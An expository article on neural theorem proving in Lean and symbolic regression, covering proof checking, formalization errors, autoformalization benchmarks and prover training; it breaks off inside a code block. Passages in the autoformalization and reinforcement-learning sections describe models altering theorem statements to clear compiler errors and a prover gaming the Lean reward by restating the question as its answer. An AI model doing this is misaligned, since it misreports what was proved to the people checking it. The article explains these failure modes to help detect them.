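# Deep learning for theorem proving and symbolic regression: what has been achieved and how results are checked

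## Proofs, formulas and what it takes to check them

Automated theorem proving uses computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits numerical data. Both are older than today's neural networks. In the mid-1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first AI program in history. By the early 1990s researchers were fitting formulas to data with genetic programming, a kind of simulated evolution. Neural networks now do much of the searching in theorem proving, and they compete with evolutionary methods in symbolic regression.

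Theorem proving and symbolic regression belong together because in both, a program proposes a plausible-looking string of symbols and somebody has to find out whether it is right. There is a very good way to check proofs, but there usually isn't one for formulas, at least from the data alone.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets so that the outputs match examples. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. It can write text of any length, including formal proofs and formulas, by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score rewards arguments that merely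 sound convincing, the model learns to produce such arguments. Yang and colleagues see the main promise of formal proof in reinforcement learning, since a machine check supplies the score automatically and does not depend on how plausible a proof sounds.

### Proof assistants and Lean

A computer can help with a proof by finding it or by checking it, a distinction that opens the Lean project's tutorial on theorem proving. Classical automated provers such as E and Vampire find proofs by deriving consequence after consequence from the axioms, and their designers often give up guaranteed correctness for speed. A proof assistant checks proofs that people write in a formal language, along with the definitions and theorems they depend on, and accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier results or from the axioms. The best known are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until recently) and Isabelle.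 Mathematicians used proof assistants for large projects well before language models could help. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Four Color Theorem in Rocq and the Kepler conjecture in HOL Light and Isabelle, both of which took experts a great deal of work. In current systems, a model finds proofs and a proof assistant checks them.

Most of these systems use the proof assistant Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its main library, Mathlib, held about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, many of them automatically generated, according to *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026). Sixty reviewers check contributions, and 28 of them can accept one. Rothgang also notes that Lean itself is not AI. It contains no neural network and does not rate theorems by how interesting they are. Even so, some of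 the most striking AI results appear in Lean. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof, produced with the company's language model Claude, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture bearing on the distribution of prime numbers.

### A theorem from statement to checked proof

Suppose two claims, p and q, both hold. Then "q and p" holds too. In Lean the theorem looks like this:

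```
theorem swapped (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p := sorry
```

The first bracket introduces p and q as propositions. The next two give the assumptions, with `hp` naming a proof of p and `hq` a proof of q. The conclusion follows the last single colon and uses ∧ for "and". Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. The proof belongs after `:=`, where `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The file still compiles, with a warning.

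To write the proof, a person (or a model) replaces `sorry` with the word `by` and a series of tactics. A tactic is a command that turns what remains to be proved into something simpler. At the start, Lean displays this:

```
p q : Prop
hp : p
hq : q
⊢ q ∧ p
```

This is a proof state. The upper lines are the available facts, and the line with the symbol ⊢ is the goal. The tactic `apply And.intro` invokes the rule that a proof of one claim and a proof of another together prove their conjunction. Lean uses the rule backwards: to get q ∧ p it is enough to get q and to get p, so the single goal gives way to two, `⊢ q` and `⊢ p`, each with the same facts above it. The available facts match these goals exactly, and the tactic `exact` hands them over:

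```
theorem swapped (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact hq
  · exact hp
```

No goals remain. Lean's *Tactics* explains that tactics are instructions for building a proof term, a single expression that represents the whole argument. Here the term is `And.intro hq hp`. Lean passes it to the kernel, a small program that only checks such terms.

Lean checks a proof by checking its type, as Yang and colleagues describe. A statement in Lean is a type, in the sense in which programmers call "whole number" or "text" a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel works out the type of `And.intro hq hp`. Since `hq` proves q and `hp` proves p, the type is q ∧ p, which is the type the theorem requires, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the proof had used `exact hp` for the goal q, Lean would have stopped with an error, because a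 proof of p is not a proof of q. The same machinery rejects false claims. An example in the Lean manual uses the tactic `decide`, which settles simple claims by calculation, to try to prove 1 ≠ 1. The tactic fails and reports that the proposition is false.

A lot follows from this division of labor. Tactics can be long, clever and full of mistakes, and it does not matter much, because the kernel examines the term they produce and ignores how they produced it. The worst a faulty tactic can do, according to the Lean manual's chapter on tactic proofs, is cause a confusing error message. A language model is in the same position as a faulty tactic. It may guess, or copy, or misunderstand the problem entirely, and if the kernel accepts the resulting term then the statement still has a proof. (Kernels are programs too and have had bugs, which is one reason people recheck important proofs with independently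 written checkers.)

### A formula as a tree

In ordinary regression, an analyst chooses the shape of a formula, such as a straight line a + bx, and a computer finds the constants that fit best. In symbolic regression, the computer must find the shape too. The input is a list of points and a set of permitted symbols (variables, constants, operations such as + and ×, and functions such as sine). The output is an expression g, built from those symbols, whose value at each point is close to the measured value.

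Programs usually store such an expression as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. Here is sin(x²)·cos x − 1, with the square written as x × x:

```
          −
        /   \
       ×     1
     /   \
   sin   cos
    |     |
    ×     x
   / \
  x   x
```

The tree has nine nodes, and the number of nodes is a common measure of a formula's complexity. Reading the tree from the top down and left to right gives a string of nine symbols: − × sin × x x cos x 1. The string needs no brackets because each operation takes a fixed number of inputs, such as two for × and one for sin. So a neural network that can write sentences can in principle write formulas, one symbol at a time.

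This formula is an easy, standard test problem. In *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026), the search program PySR, which evolves a population of trees, recovered it from 20 points between −1 and 1. PySR returned the best-fitting candidate of each size, and the one of size nine matched the target exactly.

### Why one answer is easier to check

Symbolic regression and theorem proving both involve searching enormous spaces. The symbols x, 1, sin, cos, +, − and × alone form 461,504 different trees with nine nodes and about 619 million with thirteen. Many of these trees represent the same function, but the growth is still exponential, and real problems have more variables and unknown constants. According to *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), Virgolin and Pissis showed in 2022 that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so nobody should expect a method that solves every case quickly. In theorem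 proving, there are about 285,000³, or 2 × 10¹⁶, possible sequences of three theorems from Mathlib, not counting the different ways to apply each theorem.

Searches for formulas and proofs get different feedback along the way. A slightly wrong formula usually has a slightly larger error, so a program can improve it gradually. A proof with a missing step is invalid, though the remaining goals show where the gap is.

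The bigger difference is in what a successful check establishes. The kernel examines every step of a proof before accepting it, so the theorem holds in every case it covers, even if there are infinitely many. A formula found by symbolic regression is known to fit well only at the points where it was tested.

The obvious formula for the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 at n = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is 2ⁿ⁻¹. The formula (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24)/24 looks contrived, but it also fits all five values exactly.

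| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 512 |
| (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24)/24 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 256 |

If the five numbers are the greatest possible numbers of regions formed inside a circle by joining every pair of n points on it with straight lines, then the contrived formula is correct, and six points give 31 regions. Symbolic regression programs generally prefer the shorter of two formulas that fit equally well, a sensible rule that picks the wrong formula for these data.

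Settling the matter takes an argument about circles, because arithmetic on the five numbers cannot show what they count. If the lines are drawn one at a time, each new line adds one region, plus one more for every earlier line it crosses. With n points there are n(n − 1)/2 lines, and every choice of four points produces exactly one crossing. Adding these to the original region gives 1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which multiplies out to the longer formula.

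The circle problem is one case of a general difficulty. If g fits the points x₁, …, xₙ, then so does g(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) for any constant c, because the added part is zero at every one of the points. Most of these rival formulas are complicated, and a preference for short formulas rules those out. Measurement error allows more rivals, because a formula no longer needs to fit exactly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSR*, point out that with noisy data, formulas of quite different structure can have nearly the same error and still disagree sharply outside the measured range.

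The program in *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020) found two formulas for kinetic energy from one data set: the classical mv²/2 and Einstein's formula, which also involves the speed of light. At a hundredth of the speed of light the two differ by less than one part in ten thousand, so an experimenter measuring slow objects with ordinary instruments could not choose between them. At nine tenths of the speed of light, Einstein's formula gives more than three times the classical value. Einstein's formula is the accurate one, though most engineers should still use the simpler formula.

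New data can rule a formula out. *ERBench* (2026), a test suite for equation-finding programs, starts from Karl Popper's view that a theory earns its standing by surviving attempts to refute it, and recommends testing formulas outside the range of the data that produced them. Even these tests may fail to separate the candidates, according to the paper. Other knowledge can help, such as the units of the quantities or the behavior a law must show in extreme cases. Sometimes, as with the circle, a formula can be proved from a definition.

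### Two questions to ask of any result

The first thing to check is whether the problem was stated correctly. For a proof, this means checking that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, which the kernel cannot do. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example. Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers, so it accepts a proof that some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n. The proof is valid, with n = 0, but the statement is false if read as ordinary arithmetic. For a formula, the problem statement includes the variables, the range of the data and the permitted symbols. A search without the sine function cannot return a formula that uses it, however well its best answer fits the data.

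When a kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use. Jiang and colleagues stress that this does not show that the statement matches the intended theorem, or that the result is new or important. A small error means that a formula came close at the points checked, over a certain range, but showing that it is the law behind those points takes separate evidence.

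## Writing the theorem in a form a machine can check

A formal statement of a theorem must spell out many details that mathematicians leave unsaid. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. To write this in Lean, a person must give every letter a type (natural number, real number and so on), list the assumptions, put each "for every" and "there exists" in the right order, and find a definition for every concept. Lean reports an error if these pieces do not fit together, but they can fit together and still state a different theorem from the one intended. For example, the claim that n − 1 = n for some n is false for the integers but true for Lean's natural numbers, where 0 − 1 is defined as 0.

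Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the Xena blog about Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Written as a theorem, it comes to this:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := sorry
```

The symbol ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers. The code compiles, and it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. But ℕ includes 0. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, the left side is 0³ + 0³ = 0 and the right side is 0³ = 0, so the two sides are equal and the statement is false. What is missing is the word "positive":

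```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3)
    (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := sorry
```

Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reports that Anthropic's machine-written Lean proof of the theorem ends in a statement with these three extra assumptions. Asher also found that some intermediate results differ from the papers they follow. These differences do not weaken the theorem, because the kernel checks the whole chain and only the last statement has to match what people mean by Fermat's Last Theorem.

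Buzzard's mistake is fairly safe. Nobody can prove a false statement, so a prover fails and somebody eventually looks into why. It is worse if the formal statement is weaker than the real theorem, or trivially true, because a prover may then succeed and the kernel will accept the proof.

### How statements go wrong

In the extreme case, a formalization error makes a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other. The statement is then called vacuous, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from those hypotheses. Suppose a claim concerns a real number x strictly between 2 and 3, but the person formalizing it declares x a natural number by mistake. No natural number lies strictly between 2 and 3, so Lean will accept a proof that x² = 100.

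Real mistakes are usually less obvious. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public repository, hosted by Google DeepMind, of research problems stated in Lean, and shows some statements before and after contributors fixed them. One mistake was in the definition of polynomial growth for groups, which are collections of transformations that can be combined and undone. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, at most C·nᵈ elements lie within n steps of the starting point. The first Lean definition required this for every natural number n, but the bound fails at n = 0 if d > 0, because the starting point counts as one element and C·0ᵈ is 0. The corrected definition covers only n > 0.

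The order of quantifiers matters just as much. The claim that every natural number has a larger one is true, and the claim that some natural number is larger than all the others is false, but in Lean they differ only in whether "for every" or "there exists" comes first. One problem in the repository, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, asks whether a certain kind of graph exists for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1. The Lean version fixed the set of vertices before k and r, so a single set, possibly a tiny one, had to work for every k and r.

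A small error in a definition can ruin every theorem built on it. The repository's definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But Mathlib gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, so x + 1 has coefficients of 0 for x², x³ and so on, and 0 is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem that assumed one did would have been vacuous.

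Mathlib's conventions cause similar trouble. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A model translated a textbook exercise saying that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The textbook meant invertible matrices, but the translation allows any matrix. The translated statement is therefore false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets every assumption and does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored the translation's fidelity 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

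If a problem asks for an answer but its formal statement doesn't specify the answer's type, the solver can change the answer by choosing the type. For example, 1/2 × 2 is 1 in the rational numbers but 0 in Lean's natural numbers, where division rounds down. Formal Conjectures fixes the type of the answer in advance.

Contributors to the repository had fixed 291 wrong statements. In 140 cases the formalizer had misrepresented the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis. Another 103 came from Lean's conventions, and nine from syntax errors such as a misplaced bracket. The other 39 came from the source itself, where a mathematician had left a convention unstated or the text contained an error. Attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 showed that the original question needed several extra hypotheses, and the informal version now includes them.

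### Translation by a model

Autoformalization means having a model translate ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language. According to Jiang and colleagues, early work with large language models translated mathematics into Isabelle and used the translated statements to train provers. A typical system now drafts a Lean statement ending in `sorry`, compiles it, reads the error messages and revises until Lean accepts it. *Sage* (2026) names three faults that can remain after Lean accepts a statement: dropped constraints, empty placeholders and answers given away in the question.

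The most careful measurement of whether translations are faithful is in *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight systems on 227 statements from four university textbooks. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each graded it at least 9 out of 10. In a random sample of translations by a separate system, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59.

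Working alone, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Compiler feedback helped a great deal, but the number of translations that compiled but that the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76. A model can remove an error message by changing the theorem. In one statement about analytic functions, the model's version of a condition on loops did not refer to the loop it was supposed to restrict, so the condition always held.

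With search and a specialized translation model added, the system produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, and the judges accepted 57.7%. Human reviewers checked all 67 rejected translations and confirmed 54 as errors, almost a quarter of the whole set.

Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the same statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of their translations, and a review by two other model runs attributed only four of those rejections to translation errors. These results are good evidence of progress, but they don't establish an error rate, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations and Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers of the rejected ones. The textbooks are also public and may have been in the training data.

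Textbook statements are also easier to formalize, since Mathlib has most of the definitions. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) audited seven research-level formalizations that compiled and found three unfaithful. One had `sorry` inside its central definition, one stated only half of an equivalence, and one made the probabilities trivial. The risk also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tested models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, rates the risk as relatively low for those conjectures because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

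### When Mathlib lacks the definitions

The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers. Cohomology attaches to each such shape algebraic data that roughly record its holes. Each smaller shape inside it that is also defined by polynomials determines a piece of this data, through a rule called the cycle class map. The conjecture predicts which pieces of the data come from smaller shapes. *The Cycle Map*, a set of lecture notes, constructs the map twice by different methods, once before stating the conjecture and once after.

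Mathlib does not have this map. Buzzard (2019) asked in *The Hodge Conjecture*, an online discussion, how far Lean was from stating the conjecture, and one developer answered "Quite far", noting that there was no cohomology yet. By November 2026, a statement proposed for Formal Conjectures relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code on top of Mathlib. Somebody has to check the definitions in that code before a proof of the statement could count as a proof of the conjecture. A single wrong choice could make the statement false. For example, the conjecture fails if its coefficients are whole numbers instead of fractions, by a theorem of Atiyah and Hirzebruch cited in the problem description from the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022).

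The classification of finite simple groups raises the same problem at a larger scale. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines.

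The work also found 34 noteworthy deviations from the published literature, the most substantial of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's proof takes a different route.

Whether the Lean theorem really states the classification of finite simple groups depends on its definitions. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that fix the statement's meaning, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November 2026 that he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it.

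Proving the classification of finite simple groups in Lean would rule out some errors in its definitions. If the Lean definition of the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. A proof would not rule out definitions that are too broad. If the definition of one of the infinite families mistakenly included every finite group, the theorem would be true but worthless.

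Independent constructions can help check definitions. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, builds eight of the infinite families and 15 sporadic groups, and proves their sizes and simplicity. A Lean proof that one of these groups matches its counterpart in Tau Ceti would be a strong test of both, and much easier to trust than a reading of the definitions. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, stated the classification by hand, without its proof, and defined most of the sporadic groups by short lists of generators and equations, in which a typing error is hard to see.

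Some groups are trying to fill the gaps in Mathlib on a large scale. Axiom followed the classification with *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a machine-written library of algebraic geometry with about 16 million lines. Every declaration links to the text it formalizes, which makes checking easier, though people still have to do it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large coordinated effort but fear that a hasty one would do lasting damage.

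### Catching a wrong statement

The basic safeguard is still for an expert to read the formal statement. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if a model writes all the code. A reader should first check that the main theorem is stated, since about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026 had no formal statement of it. Reading works well for a two-line statement about whole numbers, but less well when the meaning depends on thousands of lines. Even on textbook material, pairs of reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* agreed on only 76% to 91% of translations.

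Test lemmas do some of the checking that a reader would otherwise have to do. Whoever writes a definition also proves a few facts that should follow from it. For polynomials with odd coefficients, an obvious test is that x + 1 is one of them, and the faulty definition fails it. These tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. About 36% of the entries in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts of this kind.

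Another check is to try to prove the negation. In Buzzard's example, a prover would find the three zeros immediately. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on both the statements and their negations, and most of the proofs it finds turn out to rely on a mistake in the statement. A surprisingly easy proof is as suspicious as a disproof. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to one Erdős problem about infinite graphs, which helped expose a missing "at most" in the source. The direct way to rule out a vacuous statement is to produce one example that meets all the hypotheses. If the prover can prove neither the statement nor its negation, the statement may be right, or the prover may not be good enough.

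In back-translation, a model turns the Lean code into English and someone compares the result with the original. *FormalRx* (2026), which sorts fidelity errors into 28 categories, warns that the English translation can hide an error. A model that recognizes the faulty Fermat statement may write "Fermat's Last Theorem", and the comparison will miss the error.

Model judges compare the two versions directly and use little enough compute to run on every translation. In *Beyond Compilation*, human reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that the judges had accepted in the random sample. The judges' rejections were less reliable, and this problem gets worse as translators improve. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad translations and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are bad, but only 8% are correct when 1% are bad.

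Judges also miss unfaithful statements. The auditing model in *Fyan* (2026) let through 46 of them on a 300-item test. Some of the test's labels were doubtful too, since 56 of the 150 statements marked as faithful failed a stricter reading. *MathAtlas* (2026) adds that earlier work tested such judges mostly on olympiad and undergraduate mathematics and did not cover definitions, where research-level statements are most vulnerable to error.

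Lean can compare two translations of the same sentence by proving that each implies the other. Zhang and colleagues obtained such proofs for 113 of 183 pairs, and for nine pairs that GPT-5.2 had graded differently. A proof makes the equivalence certain, but both translations can still contain the same mistake.

It helps to settle a theorem's statement before starting the proof. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for formalizing whole papers in which a reviewing agent compares each target theorem with its source. The agent cannot edit the file, and proving begins only after the targets pass.

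Formal Conjectures does this for the whole field. It holds 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open problems, and people with expertise in Lean and the relevant mathematics review each contribution. Because the statements are public before a solution arrives, a solver cannot quietly adjust the question. Formal proofs of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and of the solution to the Hopf problem both used statements that were already there. So did OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, with changes only to such things as imports and notation. (Separate tools, such as Comparator, check that a submitted proof really matches the given statement.)

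Even so, an audit of 100 non-open statements from the repository found 14 that were unfaithful, and the true number may be higher. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the original but were still valid problems and at least as hard. Four were unprovable as stated. The other three were weaker than the intended claim, so a correct proof of one of them could be mistaken for a proof of the intended theorem.

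## Training a model to write formal proofs

Until recently, language models were bad at proving formally stated theorems unless they had special training. Lean code is scarce compared with ordinary text, a proof often depends on the exact name of a theorem in Mathlib, and one wrong symbol makes the whole proof fail. To train a prover, developers have to decide what the model should output, collect examples for it to imitate, and then have it practice writing proofs that the kernel checks.

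### One tactic at a time or a whole proof

A model can write a proof one tactic at a time. It reads the proof state and proposes a tactic, Lean runs the tactic, and the model reads the new proof state. Lean catches an invalid step immediately, and each new state shows what remains to be proved. However, a search program usually tries many tactics at each state, so a single theorem can take thousands of calls to the model and to Lean.

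A model can also write the whole proof at once, often after planning it in ordinary language. Lean then runs only once per attempt, but the model has to work out every intermediate proof state itself, and a single mistake makes the attempt fail.

Early provers wrote one tactic at a time, while many of the leading provers of 2025 wrote whole proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists a tactic-by-tactic prover with 7 billion weights that solved 70.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems stated in Lean. *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 73.9% for the 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which made far fewer attempts, only 32 per problem. Newer provers often work as agents that edit a file, run Lean, read the errors and revise, so they get feedback as tactic-by-tactic provers do but can still plan the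 whole proof.

### Where the examples come from

Mathlib is the obvious source of training data. A program can replay each proof and record the proof state and the tactic at every step. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) reports 144,000 pairs of state and tactic from 24,000 theorems, which is very little data for a language model.

Developers start with a model already trained on other text. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, measured how much this helps. Their prover, GPT-f, wrote proofs for Metamath, a proof assistant in which every step applies an earlier theorem with suitable substitutions. Without this earlier training, a version with about 700 million weights proved 31.6% of the theorems held back for evaluation. Training on general web text first raised this to 39.6%, and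 adding computer code, mathematics papers and a mathematics question site raised it to 42.6%.

Far more competition problems and textbook exercises exist in ordinary language than in Lean, and autoformalization can turn them into formal statements. These come without formal proofs, but a model can still practice on them because Lean's kernel checks the proofs it writes. Accurate translation matters less here than for a theorem someone wants to announce, because a mistranslated exercise is still a precise claim, and a proof of it or its negation is still a correct example. Vacuous statements are worse, since they mostly teach a model to look for contradictions in the hypotheses.

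Programs can also generate examples. When Polu and Sutskever included 100 generated proofs about adding nine-digit numbers in the training data, GPT-f's success rate on new additions rose from 12% to 76%. Today language models write much of this material and Lean filters it. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the first DeepSeek-Prover learned from synthetic Lean proofs. For daVinci-Prover, Zhu and colleagues used a general-purpose model to write most of a 33.7-billion-token collection. The collection includes plans that break theorems into lemmas, diagnoses of failed proofs, and complete sessions of an agent working with Lean.

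### Imitation and expert iteration

In supervised training, the model imitates the examples. For a tactic-by-tactic prover, the training procedure adjusts the weights to lower

−log P(tactic | proof state),

averaged over all the recorded pairs, where P is the probability that the model gives to the tactic in the recorded proof. A whole-proof model trains in the same way, with the statement in place of the proof state and the full proof in place of the tactic.

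When the existing examples run out, the model has to generate more. In expert iteration, the current model tries to prove a large set of statements, the kernel rejects the invalid proofs, and developers add the valid ones to the training data and train the model again. The new model can prove some statements the old one couldn't, which provides new proofs for the next round.

GPT-f is an early example, and training it on accepted proofs alone may not have been enough. Two rounds of adding new proofs raised the score of the model with 700 million weights only from 42.6% to 43.2%. Polu and Sutskever also trained the model to predict whether a search would prove a given goal, using both goals that earlier searches had proved and goals they had not. The search then worked first on the goals that looked most provable. With this addition, two rounds raised the score to 47.2%. Training only on accepted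 proofs discards the information in failed searches. The method needed a lot of computing, about 20,000 GPU hours for each round of searching.

Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta, replaced the separate rounds with continuous training. Many copies of the prover searched for proofs while the training procedure updated the weights, and the copies received the new weights every five minutes. They tested this method on 160 mathematical identities, such as sin(4x) = (4 sin x − 8 sin³x) cos x, in a small proof system of their own. A model trained only to imitate examples never proved more than 36% of the identities, even with a similar number of attempts. With continuous training, the prover eventually proved 91.3%.

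In smaller versions of the experiment, the prover solved 40.6% of the identities when it trained on every proof it had found and 78.1% when it trained only on the shortest proof of each goal. The results also depended on the labels used to train the predictor of provability. When every unsolved goal was labeled unprovable, the prover solved 63.1%, less than the 65.6% it solved without a predictor, because some of those goals only needed a longer search. The best version labeled each unsolved goal with the search's running estimate of its chance of being proved.

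In Lean, the gains were much larger on problems used in training. Continuous training included one half of miniF2F, without proofs, and the prover solved 58.6% of those problems at some point during training, compared with 38.5% for the imitating model in 64 attempts. On the other half, which was not used in training, the score rose from 35.3% to 41.0%. Interpreting a prover's score therefore requires knowing whether the test problems were used in training.

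### The kernel's verdict as a reward

Expert iteration learns from successful proofs and usually ignores the rest. Reinforcement learning uses both. The usual reward for a proof y of a statement x is

R(x, y) = 1 if Lean accepts y as a proof of x, and 0 otherwise.

A builder has to write the conditions into this test with care. It must reject `sorry`, new axioms and any change to the statement.

Ren and colleagues used a method called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem. In each training step, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems. If 4 of the 32 proofs for one theorem are valid, the average reward is 0.125, so each valid proof is 0.875 above average and each invalid one is 0.125 below. GRPO rescales these differences, and training makes the valid proofs more likely and the invalid ones slightly less likely in proportion to them.

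If all 32 proofs fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that theorem. This problem is called sparse reward. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem, a group of 32 attempts will contain a valid proof only about 3% of the time. The model also learns nothing from a theorem that it always proves. Ren and colleagues therefore chose problems that the model could solve but found hard.

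Breaking a theorem into subgoals makes the reward much less sparse. If a proof has five independent steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, an attempt at the whole proof succeeds one time in 100,000, so 32 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If the model can practice each step as a separate theorem, with 32 attempts at each, it solves a given step at least once about 97% of the time, and the chance of solving all five is about 84%.

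Lean can also label individual tactics. To create part of the data for daVinci-Prover, a program stopped accepted proofs partway, had a model suggest several tactics for the same proof state, and ran them all. The results showed which tactics finished the goal, which left more to prove, and which caused an error.

These labels need careful interpretation, since a valid tactic can leave a goal that is impossible to prove. Suppose the goal is to show that a real number x satisfies x ≥ 0 or x < 0. Lean accepts the tactic `left`, which chooses the first alternative, but the new goal, x ≥ 0, can't be proved because x may be negative. Rewarding every accepted tactic would encourage moves like this one. Lample and colleagues note that tactics often lead to unprovable subgoals, on which the search then wastes computation. Their provability estimates are a better guide than acceptance alone, though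 they can be wrong.

A kernel is much harder to fool than a person or another model, but a prover can still earn the reward without doing the intended work. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example where the prover must supply both the answer and the proof. Asked for all real x with x² = 4, it can answer "the set of all x with x² = 4". Lean accepts the proof, and reinforcement learning then teaches the model to restate questions. Lin and colleagues let their prover propose its own answer only when the suggested answers are all whole numbers or decimals, so it has to give an actual number.

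### AlphaProof: practicing on the problem itself

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning method that had earlier mastered chess and Go. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of Gemini translated about a million informal problems into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that this produced 80 million formal problems for practice. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each, and training on those that Lean accepted made the model better at solving harder problems.

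General training did not produce solutions to the hardest problems at the 2024 Olympiad, so AlphaProof continued training during the contest on variations of those problems that it generated itself. Each proof it found improved its chances on the next one, until it could prove the original. Rute (2024), writing on a forum for Lean users, relayed examples that a DeepMind researcher had given in a podcast, in which a variation might restrict a problem to even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit.

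Special cases like these are easier than the original problem, and their proofs often contain ideas that carry over to it. A model that earns no reward on the original can still solve some of the special cases. Similarly, the prover in *HyperTree Proof Search* improved most on the statements it had practiced on. In effect, AlphaProof makes the target problem part of its training set, which is legitimate when the aim is to prove that problem.

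AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The model has to train again for every new target, so the time is easier to justify for an important open problem than for a competition exercise.

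### DeepSeek-Prover-V2: practicing on subgoals

The Chinese company DeepSeek used two models to create its subgoals. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, was good at planning proofs but poor at completing them in Lean. Ren and colleagues asked it to explain a proof in ordinary language and then write an outline in Lean with the details missing. A simple outline of this kind might look like this:

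```
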